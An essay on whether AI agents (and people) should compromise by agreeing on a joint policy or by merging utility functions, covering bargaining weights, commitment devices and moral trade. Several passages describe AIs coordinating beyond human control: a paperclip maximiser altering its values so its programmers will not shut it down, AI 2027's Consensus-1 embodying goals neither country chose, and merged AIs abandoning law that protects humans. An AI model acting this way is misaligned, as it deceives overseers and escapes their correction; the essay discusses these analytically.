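# Agreeing on a joint policy or merging utility functions: compromise over actions and compromise over values

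## Two kinds of compromise: shared actions and merged values

Parties that want different things, whether people, groups or AI agents, can compromise in two ways. They can agree on what each will do while keeping their own values, as countries do when they sign a treaty. Or they can change their values so that they all want the same mixture of what each wanted before. Hardly anyone can simply decide to start wanting something, but a program that can rewrite its own code might be able to. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed deals to merge values since at least 2008, and some now call them "value handshakes".

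*The Hour I First Believed* (Scott Alexander, 2018) describes a conflict between two AIs. Humans have built one that wants to convert the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy have built one that wants to convert it into thumbtacks. The two expand until they meet. War would use up resources that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks, and it might leave the winner vulnerable to a third party. Both AIs predict that the paperclip AI would have a 60 per cent chance of winning and the thumbtack AI 40 per cent. They therefore look for a settlement.

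The two AIs could divide the territory by treaty. Alexander mentions half the universe each, but given the odds, the stronger AI would presumably hold out for 60 per cent. Each AI would then do as it pleased in its own share, and the treaty would govern little besides the border.

Alexander skips a settlement between the treaty and the merger. The AIs could write a single plan and both bind themselves to it. The plan would cover which planets become paperclips and which become thumbtacks (no matter who holds them), what to do when a new galaxy comes within reach, and how to answer an attack. The paperclip AI might then spend centuries running thumbtack factories while still wanting only paperclips.

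In the merger, the two AIs agree on the design of a "child" superintelligence that tries to fill the universe with paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Both then replace their own programming with the child's, so no AI that wants only paperclips remains.

An outside observer might be unable to tell the joint plan from the merger, because both could turn the same planets into the same objects in the same order. The difference lies in how the machines regard the result. The political philosopher Wendt defines a compromise as an arrangement that each party agrees to but regards as merely second-best. The joint plan fits this definition exactly, since the paperclip AI would take a universe of pure paperclips if it could get one. The merged AI would turn that universe down because its goal is the 60–40 mix, so it is a little odd to keep calling the deal a compromise once the merger is done.

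### Utilities, policies and weights

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, so that one can describe an agent's choices as a search for the highest expected number, meaning the average weighted by probability. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses the stock example of a paperclip maximiser, for which the number depends only on how many paperclips the universe contains. Saying that such a machine "wants" paperclips means only this. If a universe converted entirely to paperclips would hold N of them, a 60 per cent chance of winning the war is worth 0.6N to the paperclip AI, less whatever the war destroys. Unless a settlement gives each side more than its expected utility from war, at least one will prefer to fight.

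A policy is a plan for what to do in every situation that may arise. The paperclip AI's private policy would cover, for instance, what to do on finding an undefended thumbtack factory. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) studies how one agent should act for two principals with different utility functions. It defines a policy as a rule that takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns its next action, or a set of probabilities over next actions. A joint policy is one policy that covers the actions of all the parties to an agreement, such as the single plan in the example above. Critch and Russell's principals are in a similar position. They pick one policy together, an agent carries it out for both, and each principal still judges the results by its own utility function.

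A policy is Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it for one party without making another worse off. Suppose some planets on the paperclip side have ore better suited to thumbtacks, and some on the thumbtack side have ore better suited to paperclips. A treaty that bars both AIs from crossing the border or trading across it is then not Pareto-optimal, because swapping planets would produce more of both objects. A joint policy that puts every planet to its best use and wastes nothing is Pareto-optimal. But making paperclips everywhere is also Pareto-optimal, because making any thumbtacks would mean making fewer paperclips, so a Pareto-optimal policy avoids waste but isn't necessarily fair.

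Fairness, or at any rate the balance of power, comes in through the bargaining weights, the numbers that say how much each party's utility counts in the compromise. A merged utility function is a single utility function built from those of the parties, usually as a weighted sum:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

If U₁ is the number of paperclips and U₂ the number of thumbtacks, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in this formula do not produce the 60–40 mix that Alexander describes. When a lump of metal can become either one paperclip or one thumbtack, the paperclip adds 0.6 to the total and the thumbtack 0.4, so the merged AI turns every lump into a paperclip. The thumbtack AI ends up with nothing and would have done better to fight. The same weights can produce Alexander's mix if each AI's utility grows more slowly as its pile grows. With logarithms, for example, 0.6 log(paperclips) + 0.4 log(thumbtacks) is highest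 when exactly 60 per cent of the metal goes into paperclips. Because a weight is not a share of the goods, two AIs that had agreed on their odds of victory would still have to calculate which weights to write into their successor.

### For its own sake, or as a means

The former paperclip AI makes thumbtacks under both the joint policy and the merger, but for different reasons. Philosophers say that a thing has intrinsic value when it has value "for its own sake" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, 2002), and extrinsic value otherwise. Writers on AI draw a similar line between final goals, which an agent values in their own right, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they serve the final ones. Making thumbtacks is an instrumental goal for the AI that follows a joint policy, because it does so to keep the peace, but a final goal for the merged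 AI.

Suppose the thumbtack AI vanishes, along with any means of enforcing the deal. An AI that followed the joint policy only to keep the peace would start melting down thumbtacks, while a merged AI would keep making them because it now values them itself.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this difference. In its models, an agent chooses at every step both an action in the world and something about its future self. In the first model, it chooses the policy its future self will follow, while its utility function and beliefs stay the same. In the second, it chooses its future self's utility function, which changes its behavior because the future self adapts its policy to the new goal. An action-level compromise corresponds to the first kind of change because it binds the parties to a joint policy and leaves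 their original values in place. A value-level compromise corresponds to the second because the parties, or a successor they build, come to hold a merged utility function as their own.

How deeply two parties disagree is a separate question from whether they compromise over actions or values. Philosophers have commonly distinguished compromises over principles or deep values from compromises over interests and preferences, and many have held that the first kind is harder to reach. Räikkä (2025) re-evaluates that assumption in *When Is It Hard to Compromise?* Two parties can disagree about the things they care about most and still agree on what to do, without either of them changing what they want.

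### From a promise to a rewritten mind

Some agreements, both real and proposed, fall between shared actions and merged values. The least demanding is a bare promise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on promises, a promise seems to create an obligation directly, by an act of will. Philosophers disagree about how, and the current version of the entry sorts the main theories into four groups, which trace the obligation to a special power of the promiser, a social convention, the other person's expectations or a joint commitment. None of these theories requires the promiser to acquire a new desire.

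That is a problem for an agent that values only paperclips. Miller and colleagues illustrate it with a two-step game in which an AI promises Alice a reward if she treats it well. Once she has done so, the AI gains nothing by giving her the reward and would lose by it, so it will break its promise. Alice foresees this and treats the AI badly, which leaves it worse off than if it could have bound itself. Concern for reputation can help, though Miller and colleagues doubt that it is always enough. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that agents built on language models make "value-based commitments" to each other instead of revealing utility functions or source code, which is closer to a promise than to a merger. The paper describes how to get theoretical guarantees of cooperation from such commitments as an open question.

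An enforced contract puts outside pressure on an agent to keep its commitments. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) divides commitment devices into "soft" ones, which change the agent's incentives, for instance by a penalty for breach, and "hard" ones, which remove some of its options. An escrow payment, one of the examples in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), is a soft device. If the paperclip AI has to deposit a thousand planets and forfeits them on breaking the treaty, its utility function stays the same. Only its estimate of the consequences changes, so that it now expects more utility from keeping the treaty than from breaking it.

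Adding a desire to keep one's word changes an agent's values, but only narrowly, because the agent doesn't adopt anything the other party cares about. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could visibly alter its utility function so that breaking a promise carries a large disutility. The paperclip AI would then care about paperclips and its own honesty, but still not about thumbtacks. If the thumbtack AI released it from the promise, it would stop making thumbtacks.

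Surrogate goals, which are meant to make threats less harmful, are a related case. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) gives the example of Bob, who delegates some decisions to an AI agent. The agent gets an extra goal that means nothing to Bob, and it responds to threats against that goal as it would to threats against Bob. Alice, who makes such a threat, can still coerce the agent, but Bob is not harmed if she carries it out. The paper introduces four ways of implementing this in a language model. In one of them, code around the model prompts it to translate a threat against the surrogate goal into an ordinary threat, then prompts it in a separate context to respond to the translated version. It seems a stretch to call this a new desire, because the agent acts as if it had one only by following a rule for processing threats. Even a single added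 "goal" can therefore be a matter of policy rather than values.

A jointly built successor goes much further, but it may leave the minds of the original parties unchanged. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, defines merging roughly as two AIs creating a third, which tries to optimise a weighted average of their utility functions, and transferring all their information and physical assets to it. The paperclip AI never has to care about thumbtacks. It judges that creating the successor serves its original values, then gives up its power to act on those values. Whether it then keeps running or switches itself off doesn't affect what happens to the galaxy.

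Full self-modification is at the far end of the range. Dai mentions it as an alternative for minds that cannot merge physically. Each rewrites itself to maximise the same combined function but remains a separate agent, so merged values do not require a single mind. One speaker in *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025) applies a similar idea to the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels. The speaker says its many superintelligent Minds have "something like a value handshake" and would unite to stop any one of them that did something repulsive.

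A party that merges its values with another's then judges everything by the merged values, including its own past. In a story by Miller and colleagues, a paperclip maximiser devotes part of its utility function to human welfare so that its programmers will not turn it off. Later it grows strong enough to convert everyone into paperclips but no longer wants to. It now worries that its earlier self may have hidden a mechanism for restoring its old values, and it uses considerable computing power to search for one.

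### Two questions and three views

In a comment on *acausal normalcy*, an essay about how civilisations might arrive at common norms by reasoning about one another, a reader asked why they would settle on norms instead of each working out its ultimate values and merging its utility function with everyone else's. The commenter did not claim to know which to expect. One narrower question is whether only merging loses values. An AI that follows a joint policy keeps its original values and a merged AI does not, but if both courses produce the same number of paperclips, it is not obvious why a paperclip maximiser should object to merging. Another is whether an agreement on actions can last without merged values. A party that keeps its original values still has reasons to cheat if the balance of power shifts, unless some commitment device restrains it.

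One view is that merging is better because the parties no longer have to keep bargaining and enforcing agreements. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai concludes that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use law to keep peace among themselves. A second view is that agreeing on actions is enough. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Dai quotes and disagrees with, comes close to this view when he asks mainly that future robots be law-abiding enough to respect human property. A third view is that agreeing on actions and merging values are equivalent. By a theorem of John Harsanyi's, which Critch and Russell restate, parties with the same beliefs who choose a Pareto-optimal joint policy already act as if they were maximising a weighted sum of their utilities.

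## The case for merging values

The argument for merging starts from the costs of staying separate. Dai opened the 2008 post with two companies that want to cooperate and can either trade or merge into one firm. If they trade, they have to bargain over terms and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other does not. A merger removes some of these costs but increases agency costs, the losses an organisation suffers when the people who work for it serve their own ends instead. A bigger company has more managers to monitor, and it has to monitor them for as long as it exists.

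Two AIs face the same choice, but Dai thought that merging might suit them much better than it suits companies. An AI built to maximise a weighted average of its founders' utility functions has no other goals, so nobody has to keep supervising it. The founders only have to check, while building it, that it will maximise the agreed function. Dai expected this to be much easier than finding out what source code an existing AI is running, which is roughly what a trading partner would want to know. Some writers argue that such agents could not make credible promises to each other at all without changing their values, but Dai's case depends only on the weaker claim that trade continues to use some resources.

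If two AIs gain by merging, the merged AI and a third one would presumably gain by merging too. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. The AIs could instead stay separate and rewrite themselves to share one utility function, but then someone, such as a trusted third party, would have to verify and enforce the change. Dai noted that this process might stop at two groups, because there would be no third party left to trust.

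### Two regions

Merging values lets two AIs use each region for what it produces best. Suppose that each year a northern region can yield either 10 paperclips or 2 thumbtacks, and a southern region either 2 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. If the paperclip AI holds the south and the thumbtack AI holds the north, then working alone they make 2 paperclips and 2 thumbtacks a year. A merged AI that gives both objects equal weight makes paperclips in the north and thumbtacks in the south, for a total of 10 of each.

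A wide range of weights leads to the same split. If the merged AI puts a weight of w on paperclips and 1 − w on thumbtacks, the north is worth 10w as a paperclip region and 2(1 − w) as a thumbtack region, so it goes to paperclips whenever w is above one sixth. By the same reasoning, the south goes to thumbtacks whenever w is below five sixths. The founders could therefore disagree a good deal about their relative strength and still get 10 each.

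But they could also get 10 and 10 by trading. They could swap regions, or each could keep its region, make what the other wants and exchange the output. Merging produces nothing that perfect trade would not, so its advantage must come from saving the resources that trading uses up. Suppose that negotiating and inspecting use up one unit of each AI's output a year, which leaves them with 9 and 9, and that a merger would use up 5 units of each AI's output once. The merger would break even after five years and be ahead from then on. It would look much less attractive if it used up 5,000 units, or if trading used up almost nothing. Dai's post gives no figures for either, so the conclusion depends on the guess that AIs will need few resources to build a successor and many to keep trading.

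Founders who merge their values still have to bargain over the weights. In the discussion of the 2019 post, a reader called this a big obstacle to cooperation, for AIs as much as for humans. Dai answered that enforcement is usually the bigger problem. Large companies, for example, lose a great deal to shirking, monitoring and infighting, and skill at bargaining would not help them because nobody can enforce an agreement to stop.

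A merger would save the two AIs in the example the expense of law, since they would have no border to police and no contracts to take to court. If AIs did without law among themselves, as Dai expects, humans could not count on it for protection. Some researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that humans can shut them down or change how they work. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* argues that a corrigible AI whose successors must also obey humans could not merge with an AI that rejects such control. If merging is a large competitive advantage, the corrigible AI would fall behind, like a region-holder stuck at 2 while its neighbours make 10.

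### Checking the successor once

Everything so far assumes that the founders can tell what they have built, and that neither cheats during the handover. Dai said little about the handover, but *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional forecast of the next few years, describes one in some detail. In one of its two endings, an American and a Chinese superintelligence design a common successor called Consensus-1. Its official goal is for both countries to flourish, but it actually embodies a compromise between the two AIs' goals, which neither country chose.

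The two sides replace their old AIs in stages while each monitors the other. If one side defects when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight all of its adversary's infrastructure and the 30 per cent of its own that already runs the new AI. Hiding a datacentre is also risky, because the new AI on the cheater's territory would hunt it down. Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude that neither side needs to trust the other. They add that designing such an AI is impossible today and will become easy only when people know how to give a superintelligence the goals they intend.

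Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, doubts that the weaker party could check the successor's design. If the American AI is much more capable, the Chinese one cannot tell whether the design contains a hidden flaw in its rival's favour. It might demand so large a share in compensation that the stronger AI would refuse. Gatlen suggests that the two might prefer a lottery, which would not require them to combine their values. Suppose that a fight would have a 50 per cent chance of destroying both, a 40 per cent chance of leaving the American AI in control and a 10 per cent chance of leaving the Chinese AI in control. A contract to delete one of them at random, giving the American AI an 80 per cent chance of survival and the Chinese AI 20 per cent, would double each one's chance of winning. As Gatlen admits, though, someone would still have to make sure that the loser was gone, so unequal parties have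 trouble with verification whether they merge or not.

Another difficulty for Dai's argument is that the parties could also check a treaty enforcer just once. Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves mention this option, in the form of a new superintelligence that always obeys an agreed treaty. In a 2026 scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, three AIs design such an enforcer, Consensus-1. It gives 50 per cent of space to one of them and 25 per cent to each of the others, and they go on pursuing their separate goals. Even after it is running, they are only fairly certain that they have built the deal into it correctly. If such an enforcer is possible, the saving that Dai attributed to merging values comes mostly from having one trustworthy agent in charge. Only a merger, however, would also spare the parties from bargaining over whatever the treaty left open.

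### AIs without a utility function

An AI built as a neural network may not have a utility function that it could hand over to be merged, although Dai writes as if every AI had one. Its developers train it on data and never write down what it should want, and whatever it wants may be spread through the same billions of numbers that store its knowledge and skills. Gatlen argues that a model's values are fused with its whole architecture, and gives a 90 per cent chance that the American AI would need more than a year to extract and transplant its own values accurately. One critic of Dai's argument objected that if AIs have no explicit utility functions, saying that they could merge them is not much better than saying that humans could.

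In a 2023 reply, Dai argued that AIs which keep improving themselves will probably end up with a utility function, or some other stable and explicit record of their values, because it would protect them from drift and manipulation and make coordination easier. Dai added that AIs could merge without one by negotiating and then jointly building a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. The nearest human equivalent is perhaps a couple having and raising children, but Dai expected the process to be easier and more effective for AIs, and to take fewer resources.

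A jointly built successor is the better answer, because the founders don't have to extract anything from themselves. They only need to agree on the successor's values and know how to train it to have them. But those values are harder to check. In 2008 Dai could imagine the founders confirming that a program maximises a particular formula. If the successor is itself a neural network, there is no formula to read, and they have to infer its values from its behavior and internal workings. Merging remains possible, but it loses the easy, one-time check that made it attractive.

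Some evidence suggests that present models have preferences coherent enough to combine. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues found that independently sampled preferences of large language models are surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models. In principle, one could fit a utility function to a model's answers and include it in a weighted sum. But Dai's original argument requires more than this. The fitted function may not predict what the model would do in situations nobody asked about, and it isn't a component that one could remove and install elsewhere.

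Dai inferred from this that AIs with simple values, such as paperclip maximisers, would have an advantage over AIs that care about something as complicated as human welfare, because simple values are easier to write down and to merge.

### Shared values and poor coordination

Robin Hanson raised a more basic objection, that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai found this puzzling, since most real-world coordination costs seem to come from differences in values. *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* gives an example that supports Hanson. A car dealership's marketing department advertises particular cars, but the salespeople don't know which ones when a customer calls. Everybody wants to sell the car and nobody is hoarding information, but the two departments don't sit near each other or talk much.

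A merger of the kind Dai described would fix the dealership, because the founders transfer all their information to the successor. But coordination can fail even when everyone knows everything about the situation, as a game called Hi-Lo shows. Two players, who cannot communicate, each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High and 1 if both choose Low. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Almost everyone thinks both should obviously choose High. Yet under standard game theory, a player has reason to choose High only if the other is likely to, and the other is in the same position. By the same reasoning, a player who expects the other to choose Low should choose Low.

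Merging values does not help players whose payoffs are already identical, because averaging those payoffs leaves the game unchanged. Merging can even create such a game. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator loses 1. With separate values, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If both adopt the average of their payoffs, each gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect and 1.5 if only one cooperates. Neither then has any reason to exploit the other, and cooperating is best for a player who expects cooperation, but one who expects defection should still defect.

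Merged values can nonetheless make coordination much easier. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) studies a game in which two agents each choose "query" or a safer action, "local". Each gets 0.55 if both query and 0.35 if both stay local. An agent that queries alone loses 0.10, and its partner gets 0.50. With these payoffs, an agent should query only if it is at least 90 per cent sure that its partner will. If both agents cared about the average of the two payoffs, a mismatch would be worth 0.20 to each, and they would need to be only 30 per cent sure. Both staying local would still be an equilibrium, meaning neither could do better by changing its choice alone. The agents might therefore remain stuck there, so Hanson is right that shared values do not guarantee coordination.

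Economists have a theory of how separate players could remove the rest. Gold (2014), in *Team Reasoning, Framing and Cooperation*, compares the versions developed by Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden. The usual approach explains cooperation by changing the payoffs, for example by supposing that players care about each other's welfare. Bacharach and Sugden instead change the question each player asks. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" rather than "What should I do?", looks for the combination of actions that best serves the team, and does its own part. In Hi-Lo that combination is High and High, so both players choose High without any change in the payoffs.

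One can imitate this result by rewriting the payoffs so that the desired plan is built into the players' values. If each player valued the outcome in which both choose High at 1 and everything else at 0, neither could lose by choosing High. But they would then be indifferent between both choosing Low and failing to match at all, which they weren't before.

Hanson's objection affects the two kinds of merger Dai described differently. *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* treats ordinary individual reasoning as the special case of a team with one member. A single successor that controls both regions is such a team, so it picks High for both without having to guess a partner's choice. Two AIs that rewrite themselves to share a utility function but still act separately must guess each other's choices, unless they can communicate or reason as a team. Besides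 shared values, they need a way to settle on one plan, which is what parties to a joint policy set out to agree on.

Coordinating without merging values may not be hard for simple problems. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory tests for language models, includes a case in which two hospitals must choose between options called Alpha and Beta without communicating. Either option is fine as long as both hospitals choose the same one. Team reasoning doesn't settle which to choose, because the two best outcomes are tied. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the first or default option stands out and that the other side would think the same. Most of the models tested coordinated this way without any merging, but choosing between two options with an obvious default is much simpler than running a galaxy.

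### Super-minds

Beren Millidge (2026) makes the most ambitious recent case for merging values in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, the transcript of a talk given in December 2025. Millidge first asks why no ancient empire conquered the world, since each conquest brought land that could support more troops for the next one. Millidge's answer is that a pharaoh had to rely on generals, who might decide to become pharaoh, and officials, who might keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself instead and stay in constant contact with it. If AIs can also merge their models and utility functions, the problems that have limited the size of organisations might disappear, and separate minds might combine into "super-minds", much as single cells once combined into animals.

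Dai's argument was about saving money on contracts, while this one is about how large an agent can become. It also gives a reason to expect the merged agent's values to be less arbitrary than those of a lone paperclip maximiser. A mind that does not care about paperclips would refuse to join a super-mind that cares about nothing else, so a growing super-mind has to offer values that newcomers can accept. A reader of the online forum version, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, pointed out that the newcomer could get a share in the super-mind's values. If a mind that wants staples and has 1 per cent of the bargaining power joined a paperclip super-mind, the super-mind would then care 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples, and both might be better off.

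The founders would have to choose the weights based on the output they would produce, though, because an AI's weight can differ from its share of the goods. In the two-region example, the south makes thumbtacks only if their weight is more than one sixth, so a weight of 1 per cent would leave the thumbtack AI with nothing.

Beren Millidge is also unsure that super-minds would hold together. Minds might behave like slime moulds, whose cells gather for a time and then disperse. Parts of a super-mind might start reproducing for their own benefit, as cancer cells do. Distance makes unity harder to maintain, because a mind as large as a shell around a star could complete perhaps one thought every few minutes, and one that stretched to the next star would need years for each thought. Such a mind would have to send out successors that mostly think for themselves, and over long enough distances their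 values might diverge from its own. Dai's founders check their successor only once, when they build it, but a successor that spread across a galaxy would have to keep checking its own parts, which is the kind of agency cost Dai expected AIs to escape.

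## The case for agreeing on actions and keeping separate values

People who disagree about values usually settle what to do and leave the values as they are. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes two close friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer so much in the meat industry. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, and he eats meat most of the time because it is a bit more convenient. Suppose they share a flat and have to agree on seven dinners a week. Each would like to set the whole menu, but they settle on roast beef on Sundays, chicken on two other evenings and no meat on the remaining four.

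Victoria still thinks the chicken dinners are wrong, and Paul still wants more of them. If they merged their values, both would want the same weighted mixture of animal welfare and meat. The case for agreeing only on the menu is that it already lets them eat together in peace, without either having to care about something new.

### What a compromise leaves alone

Philosophers who write about compromise mostly mean agreements like this menu. Räikkä counts an agreement as a compromise if it is voluntary, both sides make concessions and they still partly disagree. For example, the buyer and seller of an apartment compromise when they settle on a price that the seller still considers too low and the buyer too high. If they instead come to agree on what the apartment is worth, they have not compromised, because they no longer disagree about anything.

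Peter Jones and Ian O'Flynn, whom Räikkä quotes, add that strictly speaking, people whose judgments differ compromise over what to do, not over the judgments themselves. Kappel (2018), in *How moral disagreement may ground principled moral compromise*, agrees and wonders whether it makes any sense to compromise on a basic moral commitment. Victoria can agree to two chicken dinners, but it is hard to see how she could agree to believe that chickens matter half as much. This doubt applies less to an AI whose designers can write a weighted sum into its code.

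A consensus differs from a compromise because the parties' convictions change. According to Zanetti (2011), in *Justice, Peace and Compromise*, people reach a consensus when they are all persuaded that a new position is well grounded, so they don't need to negotiate it. In a compromise, each side supports the arrangement only as long as the other side keeps its own view, so if Paul lost his taste for meat, Victoria would have no reason to keep serving the Sunday roast.

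In a conversion, only one side changes its view. Paul might visit a poultry farm, decide he was wrong about animals and stop eating them. May (2005), in *Principled Compromise and the Abortion Controversy*, calls this a correction, because the person now thinks the earlier position was mistaken. A merger of values fits none of these descriptions. Everyone ends up wanting the same thing, as in a consensus, but nobody has learned anything. The paperclip AI comes to want thumbtacks for the sake of the deal, without having found any merit in them.

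Leaving the disagreement unresolved has a drawback, because the middle option can be worse than either extreme. Räikkä imagines two doctors who favour different treatments for a heart patient, when every treatment in between is riskier than both. It would be better for one of them to give way, perhaps in return for having the final say next time. A stew with a little chicken would be a similar mistake in the flat, since Victoria couldn't eat it and Paul would hardly notice the chicken. The weekly menu avoids this by covering seven dinners at once, so that each of them can have the dinner they want on some evenings. A joint policy has the same advantage over a series of separate bargains.

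### Whether reasonable disagreement is itself a reason to compromise

Victoria compromises over meals in the flat because she lives with Paul and can't set the menu alone. May argues that in politics, practical reasons like this are the only good reasons for a moral compromise. Kappel notes that May does not extend the claim to private life, so suppose that Victoria leads a party with a majority on the town council and Paul leads the opposition. She can take meat off the menu in every school. May calls a reason to compromise pragmatic if it depends on the trouble that disagreement causes, such as parents boycotting the canteens or voters removing Victoria's party from power. A principled reason would depend only on the fact that reasonable people disagree, whether or not the disagreement caused trouble.

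May's own example is a politician who has the votes to pass the abortion policy that she considers right. May examines four arguments for a principled reason to water it down and rejects them all. Applied to school dinners, they run as follows:

- **Complexity.** Victoria should admit that the question is hard and that she might be wrong. But a menu halfway between the two parties might be wrong too, and her doubt gives her no reason to move until someone points to an actual mistake.
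- **Respect.** Victoria owes her opponents respect, but she can show it by answering their arguments carefully and working with them on other matters.
- **Accommodation.** The opposition should have a real part in the council's deliberations. A policy does not become more democratic by including a piece of everybody's view, though.
- **Reciprocity.** Fair terms of cooperation should benefit everyone who keeps to them. They need not be acceptable to every moral outlook.

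Since Victoria believes that serving meat makes the menu morally worse, she has a reason not to compromise and no reason to do so. But May allows that pragmatic reasons can be the weightiest moral reasons a politician has, because political conflict causes so much suffering. May also accepts that a compromise can bind the parties once they make it, whatever their motives.

Weinstock (2013), in *On the possibility of principled moral compromise*, replies that there are several principled reasons to compromise. People who compromise show respect for others who reason about morality as well as they do, and acknowledge their own limits. Real democratic institutions always fall short of democratic ideals, which can make compromise morally necessary. Compromises also express a desirable kind of democratic community, and often realise values better than refusing to compromise would.

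The appeal to better results is hard to distinguish from what May calls pragmatic. The point about institutions seems stronger. May assumes a decisive electoral victory, but Victoria's majority might owe something to low turnout or oddly drawn wards, which would give her a reason to give way unrelated to fear of a backlash. The appeal to equally good reasoners is harder to defend. If Paul thinks about ethics as carefully as Victoria does, his disagreement is some evidence that she is wrong. But if she becomes less sure that eating meat is wrong, she is correcting her view, and a compromise requires her to keep it. Weinstock accepts this requirement, writing that someone whose religion demanded constant compromise would not really be compromising, because after hearing the other side they would no longer think their original position best.

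Kappel, drawing on Wendt, suggests how Victoria could keep her view and still have a principled reason to compromise. She can think a meatless menu is ideally best, meaning roughly that it would be best if everyone agreed on it, but that a mixed menu is best all things considered in a town where many people don't. *What does morality require when we disagree?*, another reply to May, argues from the duty to accept democratic decisions. Most people think Paul's party should accept the council's vote even if it is sure the vote was wrong. The reply points out that this can be true only if disagreement can change what is right to do, in which case disagreement might also give Victoria a reason to compromise.

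May and Weinstock disagree about why people should compromise, but neither expects Victoria to care less about animals afterwards. In May's account, she keeps her values and adjusts her tactics. In Weinstock's, she also acts on a view about how to treat people who disagree with her. She did not get this view from Paul and may well have held it all along. An AI that values only paperclips could not have a principled reason of this kind, because it does not value respect or community. It could compromise only for pragmatic reasons, unless someone first gave it another value.

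### Law in place of shared values

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson applies a similar idea to future robots. Someone who had to emigrate would look for a country with friends in it, useful work, cheap goods and protection from theft and violence. Hardly anyone would choose based on the inhabitants' answers to the World Values Survey. Hanson thinks humans should judge robots in the same way. While robots are about as capable as people, humans should want them to be productive and law-abiding. Once robots are far more capable, humans will be more like retirees, who have little work to offer and mostly need their neighbours to respect their property.

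Hanson admits some exceptions. People might dislike robots that crowd their hiking trails, and might welcome robots that share their taste in food, because more of it would then be sold nearby. People may also have what Hanson calls "meddling preferences", which are preferences about what others value. Hanson expects these effects to be small compared with peace and productivity.

Victoria is a meddler in this sense, so she falls under the exception. A law that protects everyone's property stops the flatmates from stealing each other's food, but it doesn't address her complaint, because Paul can still buy all the chicken he likes. Hanson's argument works best for parties who mainly want to be left alone with their own things, but moral views are often about what other people do.

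But rules are easier to check than values, a practical advantage that Hanson doesn't mention. Victoria can look in the fridge to see whether Paul is keeping to the menu, but she has no comparable way to find out whether he has come to care about chickens. An inspector can likewise count the toilet breaks a company gives its staff, but could hardly establish whether the management values their comfort. If a neural network's values are as hard to read as critics of merging suggest, this is a strong point in favour of agreeing on actions.

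A reader of Hanson's post asked what would happen if the robots wanted to turn everything into paperclips. Hanson's proposal would then depend entirely on whether the law could restrain them. Another reader objected that if engineers can build robots that value obeying the law, they could presumably give them other good values too. That may be so, but a disposition to follow known rules might still be easier to specify than everything humans care about. People with very different moral views could also all want robots to have that disposition.

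### Trade between moral views

Trade goes further than law because it can give Victoria some influence over what Paul eats. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes a hypothetical contest between two movements for control of the future. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them, while animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering even if habitats disappear. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each. They could instead agree to remove the animals that the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the larger animals don't depend on, and to keep some of everything else. Tomasik supposes that this agreement would give each side a guaranteed value of 60.

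The same arithmetic applies to a shared dinner menu. Suppose Paul values the Sunday roast at 40 and meat on each other evening at 10, for a weekly total of 100. Victoria minds beef less than chicken, because one cow feeds far more people. She values a meatless Sunday at 10 and each other meatless evening at 15, also 100 in total. If they tossed a coin for control of the menu, each could expect 50. With the menu they agreed on, Paul gets 40 for the roast and 20 for the two chicken dinners, and Victoria gets 60 for her four meatless evenings. Each gains 10 over the coin toss because they gave way on different things.

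Neither has to care about what the other wants. Tomasik writes that compromise matters even to people who do not care "in the slightest" about the other side's goals. But the terms depend on power. Tomasik expects each side's share to follow its chance of winning a fight, so if Victoria owned the flat, she could probably hold out for fewer chicken dinners. Wendt maintains that compromises need not mirror the distribution of power, and Victoria might choose not to press her advantage, but this way of dividing shares does not require her to hold back.

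The gains also depend on each side caring less about additional wins once it has the ones that matter most. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that wants to build one enormous happy brain and values it at the square of its size. If M is all the available matter, an even chance of getting everything is worth M²/2 to the agent, while half the matter for certain is worth only M²/4, so it would rather fight than split the matter. Sacred values cause a different problem. According to Tomasik, people become less willing to compromise on them when offered money, but may give way in return for a concession on another sacred value. Victoria might be insulted if Paul offered her £20 for a third chicken dinner, but might consider the deal if he offered to give up eggs instead.

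In Ord's original story, Victoria agrees to give 1 per cent of her income to fight global poverty, which her friend Paul cares about deeply, and in return he becomes a vegetarian. Paul still sees nothing wrong with meat, but he thinks that several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth a small sacrifice. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest cost. Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. *Ethics trading* (Kaufman, 2015) reports a real example in which Kaufman sometimes passes up meat so that a vegan friend who misses cheese can eat some.

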